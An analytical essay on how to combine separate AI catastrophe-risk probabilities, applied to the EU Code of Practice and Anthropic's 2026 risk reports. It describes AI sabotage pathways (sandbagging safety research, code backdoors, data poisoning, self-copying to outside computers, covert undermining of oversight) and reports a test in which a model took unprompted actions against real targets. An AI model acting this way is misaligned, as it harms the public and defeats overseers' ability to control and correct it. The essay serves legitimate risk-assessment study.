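# Adding up AI catastrophe risks: when separate threat probabilities give a valid total

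## What adding threat probabilities assumes

Developers of advanced AI systems usually assess catastrophic risk one threat at a time. One team estimates how likely a system is to help someone make a biological weapon, another studies cyberattacks, and a third studies the chance that people lose control of the system. Each team may produce a probability, or what it believes is an upper bound on one. The public faces all of these threats at once, so it has an interest in knowing the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe. The obvious way to estimate that chance is to add the separate figures. Whether the sum can be trusted depends on how the teams defined and estimated those figures, not on whether the threats are independent of one another, which is what people tend to worry about first.

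This question arises in practice under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily as a way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Measure 4.1, as published on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires signatories to explain how they will judge whether each identified systemic risk is acceptable and whether "the overall systemic risk" is. The measure contains no formula for combining the separate risks, so each developer has to choose a method and justify it. Some may have no probabilities to add, because Measure 3.4 allows them to express their estimates as labels such as "moderate" or "critical".

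A *threat model* is a broad way an AI system could contribute to catastrophe, such as helping to make biological weapons. A *pathway* is one specified route to catastrophe within a threat model, such as a small group that uses the system's advice to produce and release a known virus. The *total catastrophe probability* is the probability that at least one catastrophe occurs, by any route, for a stated system, period and level of harm. Two pathways *overlap* when some outcomes count under both, and are *disjoint* otherwise.

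### The union bound

For two pathways A and B the exact rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction removes a double count, since outcomes in which both pathways lead to catastrophe appear once in P(A) and again in P(B). A probability is never negative, so leaving the subtraction out can only make the right-hand side too large:

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Course notes from the University of Southern Denmark (2024) extend this to any number of pathways by induction. Suppose the rule holds for n − 1 pathways. Treat "at least one of the first n − 1" as a single event, apply the two-event inequality to that event and the nth pathway, and the rule holds for n as well. The result is the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality:

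P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

A counting argument gives the same result without algebra. The probability that at least one listed pathway occurs counts the probability of each outcome that falls under the list only once. Adding the pathways' separate probabilities counts each of those outcomes once for every pathway it falls under. Since each falls under at least one, the sum cannot be smaller than the probability that at least one pathway occurs.

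Neither argument assumes that the pathways are independent or disjoint. Overlap makes the sum higher than the probability that at least one pathway occurs, but the sum still works as an upper bound. The sum also equals the expected number of the listed events that occur, as *The Union Bound and Extension*, a section of an online probability course, points out. Two pathways at 60% and 70% add to 130%, which is impossible as a probability but correct as an average of 1.3 events.

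The rule also works when the teams have only ceilings. If every term is at or above the true probability, the sum is at or above the true sum, and the output is again a ceiling. It is not an estimate. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an essay on the safety arguments that physicists gave for a particle collider, treats the difference between risk bounds and risk estimates as an important caveat, and recommends worst-case assumptions when judging whether a bound is reassuring enough. Four ceilings of 1% each are no evidence that the total is anywhere near 4%; they are evidence that it is not above 4%. (A ceiling derived from test results has a further weakness, because it holds only with a stated reliability such as 95%, and the chances of error accumulate along with the risks.)

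### Coverage of the list

The union bound limits the probability of the listed pathways. It limits the total catastrophe probability only if every catastrophe falls under at least one of them, a condition that goes here by the name *coverage of the list*. Where coverage fails, the correct statement has one more term:

total ≤ P(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ) + remainder,

where the *remainder* is the probability of catastrophe by routes that are not on the list. No team owns this term, and the arithmetic does not supply it. If the listed pathways add to 1% and the remainder is 2%, the ceiling is 3%, and the published 1% was a ceiling on the list alone.

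Under the Code of Practice, developers compile their own list of risks from five broad types, described in the text as "distinct but in some cases overlapping", and then add four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Even if the risks overlap, the sum of their probabilities is still a valid upper limit on the total. Omitted risks could make that sum too low, and a list compiled this way may or may not have such gaps.

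A *compound scenario*, a catastrophe that needs events from two or more threat models, can easily create a gap. For example, health services might be able to contain an outbreak, and technicians might be able to repair the damage from a cyberattack on hospitals within days. The biological team would classify the outbreak as serious but not catastrophic, and the cyber team would classify the attack the same way. If the two coincided and the death toll passed the catastrophe threshold, neither team's pathway would include the outcome, even though each team had studied one of the events.

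Two AI safety papers allow for interactions between parts of a system in different ways. Under the framework in *Safety Cases* (2024), developers first argue that each subsystem is acceptably unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome on its own. They then separately identify dangerous interactions between subsystems and argue that those are unlikely too. They can assign probabilities to these claims and aggregate them, but the framework doesn't require it. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a statistical model for monitoring AI risk over time, includes interactions in its formula by assuming that the system's risk is at most the sum of three component risks plus an interaction error ε. If the components stay within their risk budgets, then with high probability the total risk is at most the sum of those budgets plus ε. According to the paper, developers of complex systems may have to estimate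 ε explicitly instead of assuming it is small.

When the component risks are probabilities of events, ε is the part of the remainder that consists of compound scenarios. An assessor can eliminate it by listing those scenarios separately or by widening one team's definition to include them. The union bound therefore still holds when threats interact, but interaction creates outcomes that a list of single threats tends to omit.

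### Unconditional probabilities, and matching terms

Every term must also be an *unconditional probability*, which means the probability of the event averaged over everything else that may happen, including the other threats. Teams that work separately can easily produce something else. Suppose a cyber team assumes that the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, stay secure, because theft is another team's subject. On that assumption it puts a catastrophic attack at 0.3%. Suppose also that thieves have a 5% chance of getting the weights, and that after a theft the figure would be 4%. The unconditional probability is

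0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.485%.

The team's 0.3% is a correct figure for a world without theft. A sum that contains it can come out below the true total.

The error grows when two teams each assume the other's threat will not occur. Suppose threats A and B each have a 0.3% chance of occurring, with a 0.2% chance that both occur. The chance that at least one occurs is 0.3% + 0.3% − 0.2% = 0.4%. If the first team assumes B will not occur, it gives A a probability of 0.1/99.7, or about 0.1%. The second team gets the same figure for B by assuming A will not occur. The two figures add to about 0.2%, half the true total. If A and B always occurred together, both teams would report zero.

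Adding the probabilities does not understate the total risk if the threats are conditioned in a fixed order, so that only one of two teams assumes the other's threat has not occurred. If one team estimates P(A) and the other estimates P(B given not A), the exact total, P(A or B), is P(A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A). Because P(not A) is at most 1, the sum of the two estimates is never less than this total.

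A condition can also sit in the reasoning behind a number. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on risks with low probabilities and high stakes, starts from the fact that a calculated chance of disaster holds only if the argument behind the calculation is sound. With X for the disaster and S for the soundness of the argument,

P(X) = P(X given S) × P(S) + P(X given not S) × P(not S).

Safety reports typically give only P(X given S). The paper applies the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and cites a significant flaw that experts missed at the time in the safety argument for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. In its illustrative calculation, even if the chance of a flawed argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% for the experiment to be worth the risk.

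The problem grows with the number of pathways. Thirty pathways at one in a million each add to 0.003%. If the argument behind each estimate has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the pathway's real probability is 0.1% when it is wrong, these possible errors contribute about 0.03%, ten times the original sum. These inputs are made up, but they are not especially pessimistic.

The probabilities must also refer to the same system, period and level of harm. Physicists' main bound for the RHIC collider specified all three. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports it as a probability of catastrophe below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over the collider's ten-year life. AI assessments could easily be less uniform. One team might give 0.4% for each year and another 0.3% for a whole decade. Their sum, 0.7%, is a valid upper bound for any single year of the decade, because an event can't be more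 likely in one year than in all ten. But it is far too low for the decade as a whole. Ten annual terms of 0.4% add up to 4%, and adding the other team's 0.3% gives an upper bound of 4.3%.

The same applies to levels of harm. A probability for attacks that kill at least 10,000 people can be used in place of one for attacks that kill at least a million, since it includes them. The reverse substitution is not valid because it would leave out the smaller attacks. In general, each term should refer to an event at least as broad as the one the total is about.

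Adding threat probabilities assumes that they describe the same system, but a model can exist in many versions. The glossary of the Code of Practice mentions versions that developers have fine-tuned for different purposes and versions with access to different tools or with different safeguards. A cyber threat probability for a version that refuses dangerous requests does not apply to a version without those refusals, so adding it to a biological threat probability for the second version does not give a valid total for either.

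### The exact total

An assessor who knows how much the pathways overlap can do better than a ceiling. For three pathways the exact total is

P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C).

The general rule, called *inclusion-exclusion*, is to add the single probabilities, subtract those of all pairs, add those of all triples, and so on with alternating signs. Course notes from Dartmouth prove it in two ways. The rule works because each outcome is counted exactly once. For example, an outcome that falls under three pathways is added three times in the single terms, subtracted three times in the pairs and added once in the triple, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

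Stopping the inclusion-exclusion sum early gives a bound instead of the exact total. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (2025) traces the question back to Boole in the nineteenth century and restates the standard answer, that stopping after an odd number of steps gives an upper bound and stopping after an even number gives a lower one. The first step alone gives the union bound. The second step adds a lower bound, so if the single probabilities add to 1.0% and the pairwise overlaps add to 0.2%, the total lies between 0.8% and 1.0%.

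The full formula for subtracting overlap needs a probability for every combination of pathways. Four pathways require four single probabilities, six for pairs, four for triples and one for all four together, or fifteen in total. Ten pathways require 1,023. Separate teams produce only the single-pathway probabilities, so subtracting overlap requires a different kind of study and can't be done as a final adjustment to the existing ones.

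### Three totals from the same numbers

Even without joint probabilities, the separate figures limit the total to a range. The total is at least the largest figure, since that pathway alone is enough for a catastrophe, and at most their sum (or 100%, if the sum is larger). *Bounding the Chance of a Union*, a page of teaching notes, gives the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain on Saturday and 10% on Sunday. The chance of rain over the weekend is then between 40% and 50%. The notes don't narrow the range by assuming independence, which seems a poor assumption for the weather on consecutive days.

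These are the Boole–Fréchet limits, or Fréchet limits for short. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, describes them as sharp, meaning that nobody can derive tighter ones from the separate probabilities alone. In the paper's diagrams, a line of length 1 represents all possible outcomes, and each event is a strip above it whose length is the event's probability. If the strips are stacked on top of one another, they cover only the length of the longest. If they are laid end to end, they cover the sum of their lengths. Both arrangements are consistent with the same separate probabilities, so both limits are attainable.

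The lower limit, though, holds only if the inputs are true probabilities. If they are only upper limits, the largest one is not a lower limit on the total, because that threat's true probability may be close to zero.

Between the limits lies the figure that follows from independence. If the pathways are independent, the chance that none of them occurs is the product of the separate chances of escape, and the chance of at least one is

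1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p) for short.

This example uses one pathway from each of the Code's four specified risks, with invented probabilities of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. If the pathways fully overlap, so that the less likely ones occur only when the most likely one does, the total is 0.4%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.996 × 0.997 × 0.998 × 0.999 = 0.9965%. If they are disjoint, it is 1.0%. The table repeats the calculation with these probabilities multiplied by ten and by a hundred.

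| Pathway probabilities | Full overlap: largest term | Independence: 1 − ∏(1 − p) | Disjoint pathways: sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2%, 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9965% | 1.0% |
| 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 4% | 9.65% | 10% |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 40% | 69.76% | 100% |

In the top row, the independence formula and the sum differ by only 0.0035 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in any of the estimates used, so the choice between them hardly matters. In the bottom row they differ by 30 points, which is the difference between a probable outcome and a certain one. The gap is much larger there because the two totals differ only by products of probabilities, which are tiny when the probabilities are small. By inclusion-exclusion, the gap is at most the sum of the pairwise products, which is always less than half the square of the summed probabilities. This limits the gap to 0.005 points when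 the probabilities sum to 1%, and to 50 points when they sum to 100%.

Reliability engineers reached the same conclusion about small probabilities. They analyse a failure by listing its *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of component faults that suffice to cause it, and then calculate the probability that at least one combination occurs. In *Some remarks on rare-event approximation*, Collet (1996) compared the sum with the product formula and found that the sum is accurate when all the component faults have low probabilities, and that the product formula is negligibly better. For threat lists, the sum must also be small. Two hundred independent pathways at 0.5% each add to 100%, while the product formula gives about 63%.

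A sum of 100% or more is still a valid ceiling on the total risk, but it doesn't rule anything out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a similar problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. One way to find a minimum for the overall confidence in such an argument is to add up the doubts about each claim and subtract the sum from 1. If the doubts add up to 1 or more, as they do for twenty claims held with 95% confidence each, that minimum is zero. With this method, if one claim is held with 95% confidence, the assessor must be certain of every other claim to keep 95% confidence overall. The paper considers that practically impossible for the argument it examined.

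Smaller probabilities don't narrow the relative gap between the sum and the largest term. The sum is two and a half times the largest term in every row of the table. With n pathways, the sum can be at most n times the largest term, because no term exceeds the largest. The true total is at least the largest term, so for four pathways the sum overstates it at most fourfold. That error is tolerable for a short list, but with a hundred heavily overlapping pathways it could make the sum useless as an upper bound.

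Unlike the union bound, the independence formula is not a safe ceiling on the total risk, even though it always gives a lower figure than the sum when two or more terms are above zero. The total for disjoint pathways exceeds that figure in every row of the table, and so does the total for pathways that only tend to exclude one another. AI threats might tend to exclude one another for ordinary reasons. A group with limited money may pursue a biological attack or a cyberattack but not both, and a developer that withdraws its system after one catastrophe prevents others later in the same period.

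Reliability engineering may have encouraged some confusion by calling the formula the "min cut upper bound". Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that cut sets are normally not independent, since one basic event may belong to several of them, which makes them tend to occur together. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) show in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* that when cut sets are positively correlated, the probability of their intersection is larger than the product the formula subtracts, so the formula overstates the probability of at least one failure and is a real upper bound.

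Their software for nuclear risk analysis treats mutually exclusive events differently. It calculates a list of cut sets in two parts and, where both parts contain events that exclude one another, adds the two results directly, because the product formula would subtract an intersection that might not exist. They accept that adding can overstate the total. If an AI developer assigns every outcome to a single pathway to avoid double counting, the pathways are disjoint by definition and the exact total is their sum. Applying 1 − ∏(1 − p) to the same figures would subtract the overlap a second time.

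## Anthropic's risk reports: four threat models and eight pathways

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts catastrophic risk into four threat models and splits one of them into eight pathways. Its risk reports are a useful test of the rules for adding probabilities, because Anthropic explains in them how it chose these categories and what they leave out. However, it rates each threat model with words such as "low", so the ratings can't be added to give a total.

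The first report in the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It assessed only one risk, as of summer 2025, that a Claude model acting on its own would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk very low but not fully negligible. An internal team and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, each reviewed the work. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, but METR could read them and comment on whether the removals were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). According to the summary of the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine pathways to catastrophic harm.

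Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first full report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use, and gives these ratings:

| Threat model | The danger | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes later catastrophes likelier | Very low but not negligible |
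| Automated research and development | AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals exploit the speed-up | Very low |
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain a known type of weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Better-resourced groups create new weapons, with damage potentially far beyond COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

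Anthropic gives its overall judgement in two sentences. It believes that risks are low for each priority threat model, mentions "acceleration dynamics" as a caveat that is difficult to analyse, and concludes that its continued work passes a societal cost-benefit test. Neither sentence states the total risk, which the test requires because the same benefits must be weighed against all four risks together. The benefits may well outweigh the combined risk, but a judgement that each risk is low does not establish this.

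### Why "low" and "low" have no sum

Words like "very low" and "low" rank risks but don't specify how far apart the levels are, and a sum depends on those distances. Suppose "very low" meant anything under 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%. February's four ratings would then add up to between 0.1% and 1.3%, so the total could exceed the "low" band even though no single threat does. If "low" went up to 5%, which would fit the published table equally well, the sum could reach 5.3%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, the blogger thezvi doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and so considers the final rating partly a matter of impression.

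Ratings given threat by threat also depend on how finely the assessor divides the threats. A danger with a 2% probability is well above "low" on the bands just described. If the assessor splits it into forty disjoint pathways of 0.05% each, every pathway is rated "very low", although the total probability is still 2%. Anthropic has good reasons for separating novel from non-novel weapons, since they involve different attackers and safeguards. But an estimate of the overall risk has to account for the number of threat models, and rating each one "low" can't do that.

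The rating for novel weapons is also harder to add to a total because it combines a level of risk with a degree of confidence. Someone whose best estimate is 0.5% but who can't rule out 5% might describe the risk as low with substantial uncertainty. An upper bound on the total has to include the 5% figure.

Numerical bands would therefore help, but the numbers would also have to describe matching events. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and deliberately adopts no statutory threshold. The ratings table also doesn't specify a time period, so readers can't tell whether "very low" applies to the months before the next report or to a model's lifetime.

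Anthropic distinguishes *marginal* risk, what its systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, from *absolute* risk, the level that would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. It states that its sabotage rating is the same for both. Adding marginal risks across companies can miss a danger completely. Suppose an attacker could get the same help from either of two developers' models. Withdrawing one model would leave the danger unchanged, so each developer's marginal risk is zero, even though withdrawing both would remove the danger. A total for a single company also has to use the same kind of risk throughout, because a marginal figure for weapons and an absolute figure for sabotage rest on different assumptions about other developers.

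Anthropic may already have rough numbers. In an appendix on how it chooses threat models, it defines expected damages as the probability of each potential harm times its size, summed over all potential harms. It sometimes estimates this roughly and at other times reasons informally about which threats would score highly. If Anthropic published even wide ranges for the four threat models, outsiders could check whether the overall judgement follows from the separate ratings.

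### Sabotage does its harm through the other threats

Some of the overlap comes from the definitions. Anthropic defines sabotage as tampering that raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes. It prioritizes sabotage that could cause a "very large" increase in the likelihood of the other high-priority threats, and a footnote gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example. According to the next footnote, if AI models cause a 50% increase, the expected harm from sabotage is about half the expected harm from those other risks.

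An example with invented inputs shows what this does to a sum. Suppose the other threats have a combined 2% probability of causing a catastrophe if no sabotage occurs. Sabotage has a 10% chance of occurring, and it raises the 2% by half, to 3%. The total catastrophe probability is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 3% = 2.1%.

Sabotage adds 0.1 percentage points, because it has a 10% chance of happening and would add a full point if it were certain. The "half as big" footnote describes the case where it is certain. The teams can include the extra 0.1 points in the estimate for sabotage or in the one for the other threats, as long as they agree which.

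| How the teams divide the risk | Other threats | Sabotage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other teams average over sabotage, and the sabotage team adds nothing | 2.1% | 0% | 2.1% |
| The other teams assume no sabotage, and the sabotage team reports the increase | 2.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| The other teams leave out catastrophes that follow sabotage, and the sabotage team reports all of them | 1.8% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
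| Both sides include the increase | 2.1% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Neither side includes the increase | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% |

The sum is still an upper bound if both teams count the increase in risk from sabotage, though a looser one. It falls below the true total if neither team counts the increase, which happens when the weapons team assumes safeguards are intact and the sabotage team leaves any resulting attack to the weapons team. The error is small here because the assumed chance of sabotage and its effect on the baseline risk are modest. If sabotage had a 50% chance of happening and tripled the baseline, the sum would be missing 2 percentage points, as much as the baseline itself.

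Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about which row applies. Its sabotage rating concerns catastrophic outcomes "substantially enabled" by the misaligned actions of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time. In the example, the probability of sabotage followed by catastrophe is 0.3%, but in two thirds of those cases the catastrophe would have happened without the sabotage. It would be hard to tell whether any single catastrophe was one of them. "Substantially enabled" probably refers to the 0.1% that sabotage adds, although a reader could argue for the 0.3%.

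The probabilities being added also need to cover the same period. A model could sabotage safety research this year and contribute to a catastrophe several years later, because the damaged research failed to make a successor model safe. If the sabotage term counts acts committed this year and the weapons term counts attacks carried out this year, their sum isn't the risk for any single period. Dating every catastrophe by when the harm occurs would solve this, but would require forecasting models that don't exist yet. Dating each catastrophe by the act that caused it is the more natural choice for a company that reassesses its models every few months.

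Like sabotage, automated research and development contributes to catastrophe at least partly through other threats. Anthropic singles out automated AI research because it could produce "a variety of further AI-related risks". A total would therefore need the same kind of agreement for both of these threat models, which are two of the four.

### Eight representative pathways

Within the sabotage threat model, Anthropic examines eight pathways:

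1. frequent, deliberately poor work on safety research
2. a few targeted acts of sabotage against that research
3. backdoors in code that would help later misaligned models
4. poisoned training data for later models
5. a model copying itself to outside computers and operating there
6. a lasting unauthorised copy running inside Anthropic
7. sabotage of research at other large AI developers
8. sabotage of decisions in major governments

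Anthropic describes these pathways as intermediate outcomes that create the conditions for a catastrophe, and finds them easier to analyse than catastrophes. Adding the eight probabilities would give a ceiling on the chance that at least one of these outcomes occurs. To get a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe, an assessor would have to multiply each probability by the chance that a catastrophe follows before adding them. Anthropic thinks that chance is lower for self-copying than for most of the other pathways, so an unweighted sum would give self-copying too much influence.

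The pathways also overlap. A backdoor could help a later model commit sabotage by several of the other routes. A model that copied itself to less secure computers would be easier for criminals to steal, which links this pathway to the weapons threat models. In one case Anthropic separates two pathways by counting unauthorised internal copies that last less than a few days under targeted sabotage and longer-lasting ones under the sixth pathway, so that no copy counts under both. A few more rules like this would make the sum of the eight more accurate, but wouldn't add any pathways missing from the list.

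Anthropic claims that these pathways, together with unlisted ones that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar mitigations, cover "the vast majority" of the relevant risk, rather than all of it. It writes that the space of such risks is not deeply understood, and it calls the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give reasonably high overall assurance.

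If "the vast majority" meant at least 90%, and the eight listed pathways made up all of it, a combined risk of 0.9% for those pathways would imply a total of at most 1%. If they made up only half the risk, the same 0.9% would imply a total of 1.8%. But Anthropic's claim also covers similar unlisted pathways, which have no ratings of their own. So even a reader who accepts the claim can't use a figure for the eight pathways to calculate the total sabotage risk.

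The argument relies on mitigations that the pathways share. Anthropic reasons that a safeguard that works against the listed pathways should also work against similar ones that nobody has thought of. This is a sensible way to get some assurance about unknown pathways, and probably better than trying to list them all, but it also means that a single mistake can affect many estimates. Anthropic counts the model's lack of inclination towards sabotage as a mitigating factor for all eight pathways, rating it strong for three and moderate for five. If its assessment of the model's inclinations is wrong, all eight risk estimates would be too low, and the assurance about unlisted pathways would be weaker than it seemed.

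The list had nine pathways in the pilot and has eight now. That change alone doesn't show whether the risk fell, because merging two pathways shortens a list without reducing the risk.

### The August report's sum of expected harm

Anthropic published its second full report on 14 August 2026, with information up to 15 July. It renamed the sabotage threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and wrote the total risk as an explicit sum for this threat model alone. thezvi summarises this risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that safeguards fail to prevent. A computation is misaligned, roughly, if a reasonable person with full understanding would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. The models in question are Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2.

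The sum has three terms:

H = C + U + D.

C is the expected harm from misalignment that arises naturally in training and acts through the eight covered pathways. U is the expected harm from naturally arising misalignment that acts through uncovered pathways. D is the expected harm from misalignment that a human or an AI deliberately engineered, whatever pathway it takes. A list of eight pathways alone would leave out U and part of D, and Anthropic has to argue that each is low.

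Anthropic then splits C by the kind of misalignment instead of by pathway. One part comes from known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists. Another comes from unknown, severe misalignment that is *pervasive*, appearing across a broad range of inputs. The last comes from unknown, severe misalignment that is *context-dependent*, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each part is a product of three factors:

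C = p₁h₁m₁ + p₂h₂m₂ + p₃h₃m₃,

where p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and m is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Splitting C this way avoids the overlap between pathways. A harm that passes through a code backdoor and then through a government decision appears once, under the kind of misalignment that caused it. If two kinds contributed to the same harm, the assessor would still need a rule for dividing it.

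The sum is valid because the total harm is always the sum of the harms from each source, so the expected total is the sum of the expected harms, whether or not the threats are independent. The probability of at least one catastrophe, by contrast, depends on how often the threats occur together. Suppose two threats each have a 1% chance of killing a million people. Each has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, so together they have an expected harm of 20,000. If they never occur together, there is a 2% chance of a million deaths. If they always occur together, there is a 1% chance of two million. The expected harm is the same in both cases, but a catastrophe is twice as likely in the first.

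This works only if the assessor counts each harm once. If both threats end in the same million deaths because two teams count the same attack, adding 10,000 and 10,000 expected deaths doubles the true figure. If two events together kill more people than they would separately, the sum will be too low unless one of the terms includes the extra deaths.

A total in expected harm also limits the total catastrophe probability. The average can't be small if very large harms are likely, and Markov's inequality makes this exact:

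P(harm of at least t) ≤ expected harm ÷ t.

If the expected harm is 1,000 deaths, the chance of a million or more deaths is at most 0.1%. But a 0.1% chance of catastrophe doesn't determine the expected harm, which would be 1,000 deaths if the catastrophe killed a million people and eight million if it killed everyone. February's sabotage rating reads like a judgement of probability, while August's formula is for expected harm, so the same word could describe rather different risks in the two reports.

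### One budget for three launch hazards

American regulators have summed expected harms for years when licensing rocket launches. Until 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration set a separate limit for each of three hazards to the public: falling debris, toxic release, and the distant effects of an explosion's blast wave. Each hazard could cause at most 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties per launch, or thirty per million launches. In 2016, the agency replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 × 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch, summed over all three hazards.

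The old rule limited each of the three hazards to 30 × 10⁻⁶ expected casualties. A launch with 25 × 10⁻⁶ from each hazard could go ahead, at a total of 75 × 10⁻⁶, but a launch with 40 × 10⁻⁶ from debris and nothing from the other hazards could not, although its total risk was little more than half as large. The new rule allows both. Its single limit isn't stricter overall, since the three separate limits already kept the total to 90 × 10⁻⁶. The regulator now limits the total risk, which is what matters to the public, and lets the operator divide it among the hazards.

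Adding the three hazards requires a common unit. Casualties work because a casualty from debris counts the same as one from a toxic cloud. Anthropic's formula has no such unit. "Catastrophic harm" would have to cover deaths, the loss of human control over AI, and damage to safety research that might lead to either. Someone would have to decide how to compare these harms before C, U and D could be given numerical values.

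### Products of words

In August, Anthropic again supports the terms with verbal claims. It argues that known misalignment has low expected harm and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe. It considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, but its harm only somewhat likely to be mitigated. It argues with less confidence that context-dependent misalignment has low expected harm, and it again considers mitigation likely.

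None of its main claims limits how bad severe pervasive misalignment would be, so they set no upper bound on the product p₂h₂m₂. Suppose the probability were 0.01%, which most people would call very low, the harm were a billion deaths, and safeguards failed to prevent half of that harm. The expected harm would be 50,000 deaths, so a low probability doesn't by itself make this term small.

Multiplication also needs more care than addition when the factors depend on one another. Much of Anthropic's argument rests on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is false. If it is true, dangerous misalignment has a 1% probability, and 10% of the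 harm gets past the safeguards. If it is false, the figures are 20% and 90%. Averaged separately, the probability is 1.95% and the fraction that gets past is 14%, which multiply to 0.27%. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

0.95 × 1% × 10% + 0.05 × 20% × 90% = 0.995%.

That is more than three and a half times as much. The product is right only if m is the fraction in cases where misalignment has occurred. Here that is about 51%, because misalignment is mostly found where covert capabilities are strong. m must also be a fraction of the harm rather than of the incidents, since safeguards may stop many small harms and miss the few large ones. Anthropic's formula is correct if each factor is conditional in this way. A team that estimates the factors separately and multiplies them could easily get a figure that is far too low.

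thezvi calls the sum and the factors "an accounting identity", true by definition but not obviously useful, because nobody knows how to measure the pieces. He is right that the formula can't show the total is small when its inputs are unmeasured. But it does make U and D separate terms, which the February report's "vast majority" did not, so a critic can now say which term is wrong.

### What reviewers and critics disputed

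METR's review of the February report focused on one threat model, automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew partly on non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published the original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended that readers use the original.

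An unsupported rating may still be correct, but a sum of ceilings can only use what the evidence supports. If three threat models had well-supported ceilings of 0.1% each and the evidence supported only a 2% ceiling for the fourth, the ceiling on the total would be 2.3%. Nearly all of that would come from the threat with the weakest argument, even if that threat were the smallest. More work on the other three could lower the total ceiling by at most 0.3 percentage points.

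The August report has had less formal outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the authority to request an external review of it, had not done so, thezvi reports. His own strongest disagreement is with Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, the claim that keeps U low. He considers the eight pathways a reasonable list of things that could go wrong. His objection is to treating success against them as evidence about everything else. Anthropic had the eight in mind when it designed its safeguards, so they resemble exam questions that the student saw in advance. To count for much, he argues, they would have to work like a held-out test set, a group of cases kept aside during development. (Google DeepMind's safety case for scheming, which comes next, raises the question of how anyone could test a list for completeness.)

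The objection is serious, but the eight arguments still have some value because a broad safeguard, such as reviewing what a model does, could catch behaviour that nobody had listed. Estimating how often it would do so requires empirical evidence beyond the eight pathways.

A change of definition also removed some risk from the list. In February, Anthropic's account of sabotage included a model making "more innocent mistakes" in especially high-stakes situations. According to thezvi, the August scenario excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code. He points to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argues that most of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. Whether or not he is right about the incident, a catastrophe caused by an honest mistake would not come from a misaligned computation, so it belongs in none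 of C, U and D. U covers only unlisted routes for misalignment.

Cyberattacks are a larger omission from the four threat models. A security blogger notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that they have no chapter or rating of their own, yet they did more than anything else to change the assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs the model took unprompted actions against real targets. Largely because of this, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low".

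That last position is hard to reconcile with the sum. Anthropic rates D, the risk from engineered misalignment, as "low". No term is negative, so the total can't be smaller than D. As thezvi observes, the overall rating therefore can't be below "low". Comparing a total with its largest part is one of the few operations possible with verbal ratings. Anthropic could reply that "low" is a ceiling for D and that the true value may be smaller, but its argument still wouldn't support a ceiling below "low" for the total.

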